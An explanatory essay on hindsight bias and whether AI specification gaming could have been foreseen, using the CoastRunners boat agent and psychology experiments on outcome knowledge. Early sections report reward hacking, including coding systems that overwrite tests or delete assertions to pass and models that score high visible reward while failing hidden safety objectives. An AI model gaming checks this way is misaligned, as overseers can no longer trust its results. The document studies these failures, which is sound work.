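# Hindsight bias in judging whether AI gaming behaviors were predictable

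## Specification gaming, hindsight bias and what "predictable" means

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective designers gave an AI system without achieving the outcome they intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind defined it in roughly these words in *Specification gaming* (2020). Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened than one would have beforehand. It is relevant to specification gaming because cases tend to look obvious once somebody has described them, and people then disagree about whether anyone could have predicted them.

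The disagreement has practical consequences. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, warn that the bias can lead people to hold others responsible for results that were less foreseeable than they now appear, and that people who think they knew all along see no reason to change how they think. A development team might blame a colleague for missing a flaw that nobody would have spotted, or decide that such flaws are easy to spot and skip the testing that would have found the next one.

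### Training on a score

Many of the best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The trained system's rule for choosing what to do or say is called its policy. The designers' purpose affects training only through the reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, a policy optimizes the reward actually implemented, whatever its designer had in mind.

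Designers seldom have a number that measures exactly what they want, so they use a stand-in that is easier to compute. For language models, the stand-in usually comes from human ratings, ratings by another AI model, or a program that checks the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true reward as r\* and the stand-in as r̃, and locates the problem in cases where r̃ and r\* rank two outputs differently. Early in training, outputs with a high r̃ are generally good. Heavy optimization then pushes the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where r̃ and r\* diverge. This makes failures hard to forecast, because a stand-in can look sound on all the behavior its designers have seen and fail only on behavior that the policy has not yet produced.

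A loophole is a flaw in the objective, the grader or the environment that lets a system score well without doing the task. An exploit is the particular behavior a system uses to take advantage of a loophole. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The loophole was that the bottom face can be high without stacking, and the exploit was to flip the red block over.

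Many recent papers call all this reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, use both terms for the same failures. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what models learn from flawed rewards during training, and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use. Below, the two terms mean the same thing.

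### The boat race

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software for training and testing AI agents on ordinary computer programs. It included a thousand environments, many of them browser games, and hundreds were ready for reinforcement learning. One of the games OpenAI had been training agents on was CoastRunners, a boat race.

Most people who play CoastRunners think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the team assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

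The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon instead of racing. It turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players. The loophole was that targets reappear and every hit earns points wherever the boat is going, and the agent exploited it by circling in the lagoon.

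The post is good but imperfect evidence of what the team expected. Clark and Amodei wrote it after seeing the result, so they were describing their assumption from memory. Their account is more credible because it does not flatter them and because they had acted on the assumption by using the game as a benchmark.

Later tellings are less reliable. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes a single high-score barrel in the center of the course and a boat that set itself on fire to run over the barrel again. In 2016 there were three targets in a lagoon, and the agent scored well despite accidental fires. Clark also recalls that the boat seemed to contain "the things we saw ahead of us." Stories get neater over nine years without anyone acting in bad faith, which is a reason to prefer accounts written at the time.

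The 2016 post and the 2020 DeepMind article deal mostly with game players and simulated robots, but the problem has since appeared in language models. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding systems that overwrite their tests, delete assertions or end a program early to pass. Çağatan and Zhao turned a set of older safety tests into text and found that current models, without further training, earned high visible reward while doing worse on a hidden safety objective. The boat race remains a convenient example because it is simple and the researchers reported what they had expected.

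### Hindsight bias and its three components

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, illustrate the bias with a voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency. After the victory, the same voter concludes that the chances in August were at least 80 percent. Baruch Fischhoff, whose 1975 experiments opened the field, used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable.

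Psychologists now separate three components:

- **Memory distortion** is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). An engineer who gave the boat a one-in-five chance of gaming its score, and later recalls having said one in two, shows it.
- **Foreseeability** is the impression that one could have known ("I knew it would happen"). A reader shows it who hears about the lagoon and feels sure of having been able to call it.
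- **Inevitability** is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"). Here the claim is about the world, and the judge's own powers do not come into it.

Researchers disagree about how closely these are related. *How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies of political elections in which memory distortions and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes ran in opposite directions. A fourth study found a similar separation between memory distortion and inevitability. Roese and Vohs prefer a hierarchy, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, in which a belief at one level can influence the level beneath it, but they concede that the evidence for it is sparse.

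The separation matters for specification gaming whichever side is right. Someone who first learns of the boat race from an article never made a forecast about it, so they have no forecast to misremember, but they can still overrate how foreseeable it was. An accurate memory therefore does not prove that a judgment is free of the bias.

The claim that the agent was bound to circle the lagoon is partly true. Circling scored higher than finishing the course, so a strong enough learning algorithm would have tended toward it or toward something that scored higher still. But a weaker algorithm can miss an intricate solution and end up closer to what the designers wanted, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. The outcome depended on the scoring rule, the layout of the targets and the strength of the algorithm. Someone who now calls it inevitable is usually relying on one decisive fact, that circling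 scored higher, which they learned from the result.

Researchers measure hindsight bias in two ways. In one, the same people estimate the probability of an event beforehand and try to recall their estimate afterwards. In the other, a foresight group estimates the probability without knowing the outcome, while a hindsight group knows the outcome and must try to answer as if it did not. The bias in the second design is the hindsight group's average probability minus the foresight group's.

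Designers can still learn from the boat race. One who has read about it should expect agents to circle wherever targets reappear. According to Roese and Vohs, using this knowledge to plan the next project is ordinary learning, and the error begins when people use it to judge a decision made without it.

### Predictable by whom, when, and from what

"It was predictable" sounds like a statement about an event. It is closer to a statement about an event and a forecaster, and it is incomplete until the forecaster has been described. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this exact. Fix a family F of predictors with a limited budget of data and computing power. Each predictor p̂ gives probabilities for an outcome v, and a scoring rule S penalizes it for the distance between the two. The unpredictability of the outcome is then

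Q = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂, v)],

which is the expected penalty of the best predictor in the family. A different family, or different information, gives a different Q for the same event. In ordinary language this comes to five questions, and the boat race gets a different answer to each.

Whether the exploit was predictable depends on who is meant to have predicted it. The people closest to the project included an expert, Amodei, who was a joint first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). That paper appeared six months before the post and has a whole section on reward hacking. If that expertise did not prevent the assumption about CoastRunners, it is hard to believe that "anyone" could have foreseen the exploit. A keen player of the game might have known about the lagoon, but nobody seems to have asked one.

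A forecast made before training is more valuable than one made halfway through, when a boat-racing agent's score is climbing but it has not finished a race. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes predictors that run before a system acts from those that see its output first. The second kind can be very useful for catching a failure, but someone who has already watched the boat circle is reporting an observation rather than making a prediction.

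**From what information?** Much of the theory was already old. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out when designers can add rewards to a task without changing which policy is best. The safe additions have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the situations before and after a move, Φ assigns a value to each situation, and γ is the discount on future reward. With γ equal to 1, these additions cancel out over any route that returns to its starting point, so going in circles gains nothing.

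Klassen (2016) showed what happens otherwise in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presented in a University of Toronto class on 24 November 2016, less than a month before the OpenAI post. In the example, a bicycle loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each time. If the step back also loses the 3 points, as the formula requires, each pair of steps loses 2 points, which removes the incentive to repeat it. The slides also quote researchers who in 1998 had rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal, with no penalty for driving away, and found that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

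Reappearing targets fail the same test, since a boat can return to where it started with more points than it had. Someone who knew the theorem and knew that the targets reappeared could therefore have warned, without training an agent, that the best policy might change. They could not have known from this alone whether it would change, or whether a given algorithm would find the new one. Clark and Amodei do not report whether anyone on the team had checked, before training began, how the targets behaved.

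**How specifically?** Here are four forecasts that someone might have made in the summer of 2016, each harder than the one before:

1. Reward hacking will become more common as agents and environments grow more complex.
2. At least one agent trained on racing games will score well without finishing.
3. The CoastRunners agent will go in circles to hit reappearing targets.
4. It will do so in the lagoon, with three targets, and beat human players by about 20 percent.

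Amodei and colleagues did make the first forecast, in nearly those words, and added that agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. They deserve credit for that foresight. But the first forecast is far from the third, and Clark and Amodei called the behavior "unexpected" when it occurred. Clark's later memory of things "we saw ahead of us" is fair if it refers to the first forecast. It would be a mistake to give them credit for the fourth because they made the first.

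A warning that gives no probability is nearly impossible to prove wrong. The usual way to score forecasts that do give one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose, for illustration, that agents exhibit gaming in 10 out of 100 games. A pessimist who gives a 90 percent chance of gaming every time gets a Brier score of 0.73, while someone who says 10 percent every time gets 0.09. But if people retell only the boat race, the pessimist seems to be the better forecaster.

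Even an ideal forecaster will not reach a Brier score of zero when the outcome depends partly on chance. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a best possible score of 0.21. Likewise, a good forecast may give an exploit a 40 percent chance, and if the exploit then occurs, that does not show the forecast should have been 95 percent.

### Two claims to test

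The first claim is that people could have foreseen exploits like the one in the lagoon. The second is that such exploits seem foreseeable only to people who already know about them. Both can be true of the same event once the five questions are answered, although they contradict each other when stated this simply. A specialist may be able to foresee the general class of exploit even though almost nobody could foresee the particular one.

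The two claims also require different evidence. Supporting the first requires dated forecasts, including the ones that failed, because successful warnings alone don't show how many others were false alarms. Supporting the second requires comparing people who know the outcome with similar people who don't, with both groups judging the same system from the same description. The boat race provides neither kind of evidence, since there was a general warning in June 2016 and a mistaken assumption about one game, but nobody gave a probability.

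## Laboratory experiments on knowing the outcome

Nobody put a probability on the boat race beforehand, but psychologists have compared foresight and hindsight groups on other events since the early 1970s. Both groups judge how likely an outcome was, and the only difference is that the hindsight group knows what happened (outcome knowledge).

Fischhoff ran his experiments as a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports three of them.

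### One passage and four endings

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know well. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and their troops suffered from the heat and the cold. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. Each passage came with four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

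Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. A foresight group read the passage alone. Each of four hindsight groups read the same passage plus a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Three of those four sentences were false, so a rise in all four groups could not come from students recognizing what had really happened. Everybody then estimated how likely each outcome had been in the light of the passage, using four figures that added up to 100 percent. English-speaking students who read about the war gave these averages:

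| Outcome | Foresight group | Group told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Whichever ending the students heard, they judged it more likely than the foresight group did. The right-hand column therefore adds up to 170.6 percent, which is possible because each figure comes from a different group.

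Fischhoff ran the design six times with different events and classes, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, participants who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the foresight group did, and 22 of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The differences ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Just over 70 percent of the hindsight participants rated the reported outcome above the foresight group's average, so a few extreme answers did not produce the result. Only 2.1 percent of the hindsight participants called it certain.

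Ten points is a bigger change for an outcome that starts at 6 percent than for one that starts at 44 percent, so Fischhoff also compared odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On average, reporting an outcome multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96. If a reader would have given the boat's circling a 20 percent chance in advance, doubling the odds would raise that to 33 percent, which is noticeably higher but still far from making the circling seem obvious.

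The multiplier varied from 1.2 to 3.5 and was generally larger for outcomes that the foresight group had thought unlikely. The probability given to one ending of the Atlanta story, for example, rose from 11.2 percent in foresight to 30.6 percent in hindsight. If the pattern is real, readers will most exaggerate the predictability of the strangest exploits. But part of the pattern could be an artifact. Fischhoff calculated the multiplier by dividing by the foresight odds, so a foresight group that happened to guess low would both make the outcome look unlikely and raise the multiplier. Most groups had about 20 students, few enough for low guesses by chance to be common.

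Knowing the outcome also changed how relevant particular facts seemed. The passage about the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students in the foresight group rated this fact 4.28. Those told of a British victory rated it 5.78, presumably because they now thought the British had learned from the reverses, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Some facts seemed important to everyone, such as the governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas "once and for all." Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear." Similarly, the reappearance of the targets in CoastRunners seems like one detail of the game among many until someone mentions that the boat circled in a lagoon to hit them repeatedly.

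### Setting the ending aside

Assigning an outcome a higher probability in hindsight does no harm if people know that the outcome has influenced their judgment and can correct for it. Fischhoff's second experiment tested whether they can. Eighty statistics students read the four passages, each with an outcome, and Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have without knowing it.

They could barely ignore the outcome. In 13 of 16 comparisons they still rated the reported outcome above the foresight average, by 9.2 points overall, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. In 14 of the 16 cases, their four probabilities, taken together, were closer to those of people who had not tried to ignore the outcome than to those of people who had never heard it. Their relevance ratings also shifted. Students trying to disregard a British victory still believed they would have noticed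 the importance of those sharp reverses.

This experiment has two weak points. Fischhoff took the foresight figures from the first experiment, so he did not randomly assign students to hear an outcome or not. The effect also nearly vanished for the war. Students who were told that the British had won, and to ignore this, gave a British victory a probability of 29.8 percent, compared with 29.4 percent in the foresight group. For two of the other endings, students who were told the outcome rated it slightly less likely than the foresight group did. Fischhoff could find no reason for this apart from sampling error. The average effect of 9.2 points therefore comes mostly from the Atlanta case and the two patient cases.

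In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities had answered. Fischhoff told them that those students had not known the outcome. Some of the 94 did not know it either, so this experiment had the randomly assigned comparison group that the second lacked. Compared with this group, the students who knew the outcome credited the other students with more foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. Their guesses were also close to the answers people had given for themselves in the earlier experiments. Fischhoff concluded that people judge what a stranger would have thought by asking what they themselves would have thought, and that they misjudge their own case.

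A manager reviewing a failed training run has much the same task as these students. The manager, who learned in May what happened, has to decide what an engineer should have expected in March.

### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's visits

The students in these experiments never made forecasts. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports an experiment with students who did. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space program. Some time after the trip, the researchers asked the same students, without warning, to repeat the probabilities they had given, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

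About three-quarters of the participants generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent among those who recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84 percent among those who did so after three to six months, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that people hardly notice when something doesn't happen, and so have less to adjust their memories to. They also pointed out that these trips produced less than many observers had expected, so some of the non-events may have been memorable surprises.

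The distortion hid the students' mistakes from them. They believed that 10 percent of the events they had given no chance had happened, as had 16 percent of those they had given a 5 percent chance. But among the events they remembered rating below 30 percent, they believed hardly any had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a person who gave something a 30 percent chance and later remembers having said 50. That person may resolve to be ready next time for anything with a 50 percent chance, and will then be unprepared when something they gave a 30 percent chance happens.

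Making a forecast did little to prevent hindsight bias once students could no longer see their questionnaire. Students who had made no forecast, and instead reconstructed what they would have said, showed a similar bias. Only 53 percent of the forecasters were in class for the second questionnaire, which leaves some uncertainty about who stayed in the study. Fischhoff and Beyth mailed it to the absentees who had left an address, and those who replied showed the bias at least as clearly as those who had been in class.

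### When the outcome is a research finding

Developers usually discover an exploit by training a system and looking at what it does, so an exploit is more like an experimental result than like a war or a state visit. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, studied how people judge experimental results. Psychologists were under growing pressure to show that their research was informative, and an observer who finds a result highly predictable may conclude that the study was unnecessary. Slovic and Fischhoff wanted to know whether that observer could really have predicted the result.

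Participants read how researchers had set up an experiment. In one example, researchers injected a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, then put it in a cage with the newborn pups to see whether it would behave like a mother. The hindsight group learned the result, while the foresight group only imagined the experiment coming out that way. Both groups judged how surprising the result was, or would be, and how likely it was to occur again if the experiment were repeated. People who had learned the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to replicate.

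When asked whether the result would be repeated, the hindsight group knew that the first rat had acted like a mother, and the foresight group was supposing that it had. Both groups could therefore use the first rat as evidence about the second, and it was reasonable for that evidence to raise their confidence. The hindsight group was still more confident than the foresight group, and it is difficult to see what it had learned that could justify the difference.

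The bias can also distort forecasts. The hindsight group was overconfident about experiments that nobody had run yet. Similarly, someone told that one agent circled in a lagoon may be too sure that the next agent will do the same, compared with someone who only imagines the first case.

Slovic and Fischhoff then tried to reduce the effect by asking participants to explain how the experiment could have had the opposite result (described in Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023, *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*). A participant who knew that the rat had mothered the pups would have to explain why it might have ignored them. The hindsight effect shrank but did not disappear, so some of the original confidence came from never having considered the alternative. People in the foresight group don't need this instruction because, as far as they know, either result is possible.

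Readers of research usually get an explanation along with the result, and the explanation seems to strengthen hindsight bias. Munnich and colleagues cite an experiment by Wong (1995) in which participants read about twelve studies of teaching methods. Wong gave some participants the real finding and others its opposite, with or without an explanation. Participants rated the findings as more obvious when an explanation came with them. OpenAI's post on the boat race likewise presents the boat's circling together with the reason for it.

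### Replications and the size of the effect

Many classic findings in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated them, so the replication record for hindsight bias should be checked carefully. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. For each value of d, the last column of the table below shows how often a random person from the hindsight group would give a higher probability than a random person from the other group, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. With no effect, this would happen half the time.

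Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated two of the experiments and reproduced the original effect both times. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replication attempts. It lists an average effect size (d) of 0.60 for the 2021 replication of the second experiment in Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in which people try to ignore the outcome, and 0.40 for that of the first experiment in Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

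Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in Brazil for *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* and found no significant difference between people with and without outcome knowledge. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, d was 0.12. Their abstract gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

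Two meta-analyses estimated the average size of hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found an average correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, or a d of about 0.35. *A meta-analysis of research on hindsight bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) found an average d of 0.39 across 95 studies.

| Source | What it covers | Size | d | Hindsight answer is higher |
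|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fischhoff's second experiment | 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues | Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment | 608 people | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff's second experiment | 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Meta-analysis | 122 studies | about 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | Meta-analysis | 95 studies | 0.39 | 61% |

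The Brazilian result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because one of the successful replications used the same experiment. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.60 and 0.12. The population, the translation or the way participants took the test may have contributed. FORRT's atlas lists another failed replication of Fischhoff's study, by Pinto in 2024.

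Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias in both of the usual designs at once by having each participant make three judgments in a row about two scenarios. They also reversed the usual order, and when participants answered first with hindsight instructions and then with foresight instructions, the probabilities they gave went down. People can therefore discount an outcome to some extent when the question makes clear that they should, which fits the slightly smaller shifts in Fischhoff's second and third experiments.

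Munnich and colleagues found very little bias about research findings. They gave four short descriptions of real psychological studies, including one on early television exposure and language delay, to 112 online workers and then to 166 psychology students. Among the online workers, those who did not know the results were on average the most surprised by them on all four topics, but the difference was clearly significant only for television. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought the results were to replicate. Among the students, surprise did not differ reliably between groups, and expected replication differed on only one topic.

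The failure to find an effect here is only weak evidence that there was none. Before giving their ratings, people in the foresight group had to explain why the actual result might occur, which can itself make that result seem more likely. People in every group then had to explain a different result, much like the exercise Slovic and Fischhoff had used to weaken the bias. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the effect they were looking for. Each group also had only 37 people, so an effect as large as 0.40 would reach significance on a given topic only about four times in ten.

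Overall, the evidence supports a small to moderate effect that researchers usually, but not always, find. An individual judgment can easily be free of it, since the person who knows the outcome gives the higher probability in only 61 percent of pairs. So pointing out that hindsight bias exists is not enough to rebut someone who calls an exploit obvious.

Experience with the task may also reduce the bias. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) report this as one of Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's findings and treat it as something any good theory of hindsight has to explain. People who train reinforcement learning agents professionally might therefore be less prone to the bias than the students in these experiments, at least when judging the kind of system they work on.

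### How an ending comes to look likely

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people fit the outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it. To make sense of the outcome, they give more weight to facts that point to it and reinterpret the others. If they are then asked for a probability, they base it on this revised understanding. This would explain the changes in judged relevance. It would also explain why people can't undo the effect when asked, since making sense of things comes so naturally that they may not notice they have done it, and they can't return to their earlier understanding.

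Another possibility is that they reason backwards from the outcome to the situation that came before it. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. In the boat race, the path back is obvious, from the circling to the reappearing targets to the rule that awards points for hitting them. Someone looking at the game before training would have seen many other rules and details, most of which played no part in the circling.

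Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a prominent number and adjust it too little. A person who knows that something happened might start from 100 percent and not come down far enough. The students who recalled their Nixon forecasts could similarly have started from how likely the event seemed to them at the time of recall. Anchoring explains well why people correct too little, but by itself it does not explain why people judged the British officers' setbacks more important when told that the British had won.

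Roese and Vohs add that people may mistake the ease of understanding an outcome for its earlier likelihood. Munnich and colleagues describe a test of this idea by Sanna and colleagues (2002), which returned to the war in Nepal. Participants who had to list two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely, while those who had to list ten saw it as less likely. The second group presumably had more arguments for the alternative, but they seem to have taken the effort of finding them as evidence against it.

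Roese and Vohs also attribute hindsight bias partly to motives. People like to believe they would have known the outcome, as Fischhoff also observed in 1975. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, an article on medical training, reports that researchers consider motives less important than cognitive processes.

These explanations are compatible, and probably more than one is right. Blank, Musch and Pohl concluded that no single theory covers every form of the bias, and some forms look little like judgments about history. In one, participants watch a blurred image gradually become clear. Once they know what it shows, they think they could have recognized it much earlier than they or other people actually did. Someone who reviews recordings of a training run, knowing that the agent ended up circling, could make the same error about when the circling became visible.

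People also find explanations easily because they have so many to choose from. Fischhoff's later essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* gives the example of opposing proverbs, such as "haste makes waste" and "he who hesitates is lost," one of which will sound wise whatever happens. The essay compares this to overfitting in statistics, where an analyst with enough possible causes can account for any set of past events, but the formula then fails on new ones. People can explain AI behavior just as freely. If an agent exploits a loophole, they can say that optimization finds flaws, and if it doesn't, they can say that the agent was too weak to find this one. Both explanations can be true, but someone who held both before training had not predicted whether the agent would exploit the loophole.

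### When surprise weakens or reverses the effect

Blank, Musch and Pohl describe the influence of surprise on hindsight bias as complex, with studies finding conflicting results. Sometimes a very surprising outcome protects people from the bias, which seems natural because someone who was astonished should remember not having expected it. Researchers have even found reversals, in which people judge an outcome less foreseeable after it has occurred.

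The psychologist Mark Pezzo proposed in 2003 that hindsight bias after a surprising outcome depends on whether people can explain it. Surprise makes them look for reasons. If they find a good one, the surprise fades and the outcome seems to have been predictable. If they find none, they remain surprised, and the bias is weak or reversed. The source of the reason may matter too. Munnich and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Maguire and colleagues about a person who overslept on the day of an important meeting. Participants who received a plausible reason, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm clock, were less surprised than those who had to think of one themselves.

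On this account, the boat race should produce strong hindsight bias. The circling may surprise a reader at first, but one sentence about the scoring rule explains it. An exploit that its discoverers can't explain should stay surprising for longer, and people should be slower to claim they could have predicted it.

Surprise can also affect one component of hindsight bias without affecting another. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable an outcome was, both before and after learning it. Afterwards, they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before, yet their memory of what they had expected shifted 7.2 points toward the actual outcome. An engineer who sincerely says "nobody could have seen this coming" may therefore still remember their forecast as closer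 to the outcome than it was.

### Could the shift be legitimate learning?

A serious objection to calling any of this a bias is that outcomes are evidence. A person who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas, and perhaps should rate their chances higher than before.

Fischhoff acknowledged that learning an outcome can justify changing an estimate. If a judge has seen four wars just like the one in question, and the Gurkhas won two of them, the judge can properly raise the estimate above 50 percent after another Gurkha victory. Fischhoff and Beyth made the same argument with an urn that contains an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets two red and two blue. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate for blue should go up.

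A simple model shows how large such a shift can be. Suppose an observer has no idea which of four outcomes is the most common in events of some kind. Give each outcome a starting count of 1, and let its probability be its count divided by the total, which is 1/4. The observer then sees one of them happen. Its count becomes 2 and the total becomes 5, so its probability rises to 2/5. Its odds go from 1/3 to 2/3. They have exactly doubled, which is almost the same as Fischhoff's average of 1.96. In general, for an outcome with a starting count of a, one occurrence multiplies the odds by

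(a + 1) / a,

and this is larger when a is small. A sensible learner would therefore also show the largest gains for the least likely outcomes.

Nothing suggests that the students reasoned like this, and they knew more about wars and riots than the observer in the model. But the calculation shows that neither the size nor the pattern of the shift in Fischhoff's first experiment proves that anyone made an error. Fischhoff acknowledged this. There is no agreed way to determine the right probability for a unique event, so it is hard to say how justified the shift was. He thought the students were mostly reading inevitability into the evidence, but he based this on historians' observations.

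The other experiments are much harder to explain as learning, because the outcome was irrelevant to the questions asked. In the second experiment, the students had to say what they would have answered without knowing the outcome, and in the third, what other people had answered without knowing it. A student may learn something about the Gurkhas from their victory, but not what another student who never heard of it thought. The Nixon study is the clearest case. The students had written down their forecasts, so each recollection was either right or wrong, and the wrong ones leaned toward what had happened. In Slovic and Fischhoff's study, both groups had the same first result to learn from.

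Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed in 2000 that hindsight bias is a by-product of updating one's knowledge. In their model, called RAFT, people who can't recall an earlier answer work it out again from what they know now. If they have learned something in the meantime, they remember their answer as closer to the truth than it was.

Groß and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by having people estimate real quantities, such as the populations of countries. Learning some of the true figures improved people's estimates of others they had not been shown. It could also shift their memory of their own earlier estimates toward the truth, even for items whose true value they never saw, so general learning about the subject was enough to produce hindsight bias. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, a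 conceptual replication, which tests the original claim with a different procedure.

If this account is right, it makes sense for people to learn from the outcome, but they still misremember what they expected beforehand, and the more they learn, the more they can misremember.

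## Studies of courts, patent decisions, accident reviews and encyclopedia articles

Jurors in a negligence trial have much the same task as Fischhoff's students who tried to ignore the ending of a story. They have to decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, given what the defendant could have known before the accident, even though they know the accident happened. Someone who reads about an exploit and asks whether a competent developer should have foreseen it is in a similar position.

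### The flood in Duluth

American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Suppose a precaution costs B, and without it an accident has probability P and would do damage L. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment around this formula. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a recording of testimony and slides, lasting about half an hour, on whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge in winter, when no ships used it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The testimony was mixed. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but never as high as the bridge. One dock inspector had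 seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector claimed it had happened four or five times in forty years but couldn't say when.

The foresight group heard this testimony presented as a hearing of the city's planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The hindsight group heard almost the same testimony presented as a trial. In the trial, the city had not hired anyone. During the bridge's first winter, a barge and ice jammed under it and caused a flood that damaged a bakery, and the bakery's owner sued. The judge told participants to rely only on information available when the city made its decision. Another group heard the trial with extra warnings. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, and the city's lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood.

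In the foresight group, 24 percent (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator. In the hindsight group, 57.7 percent (15 of 26) held the city liable for not hiring one. The warnings made almost no difference: 56.0 percent (14 of 25) of those who heard them held the city liable. Most students in the two trial groups found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the foresight group would have made. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the foresight group and the two trial groups combined is 11 to 54 percentage points.

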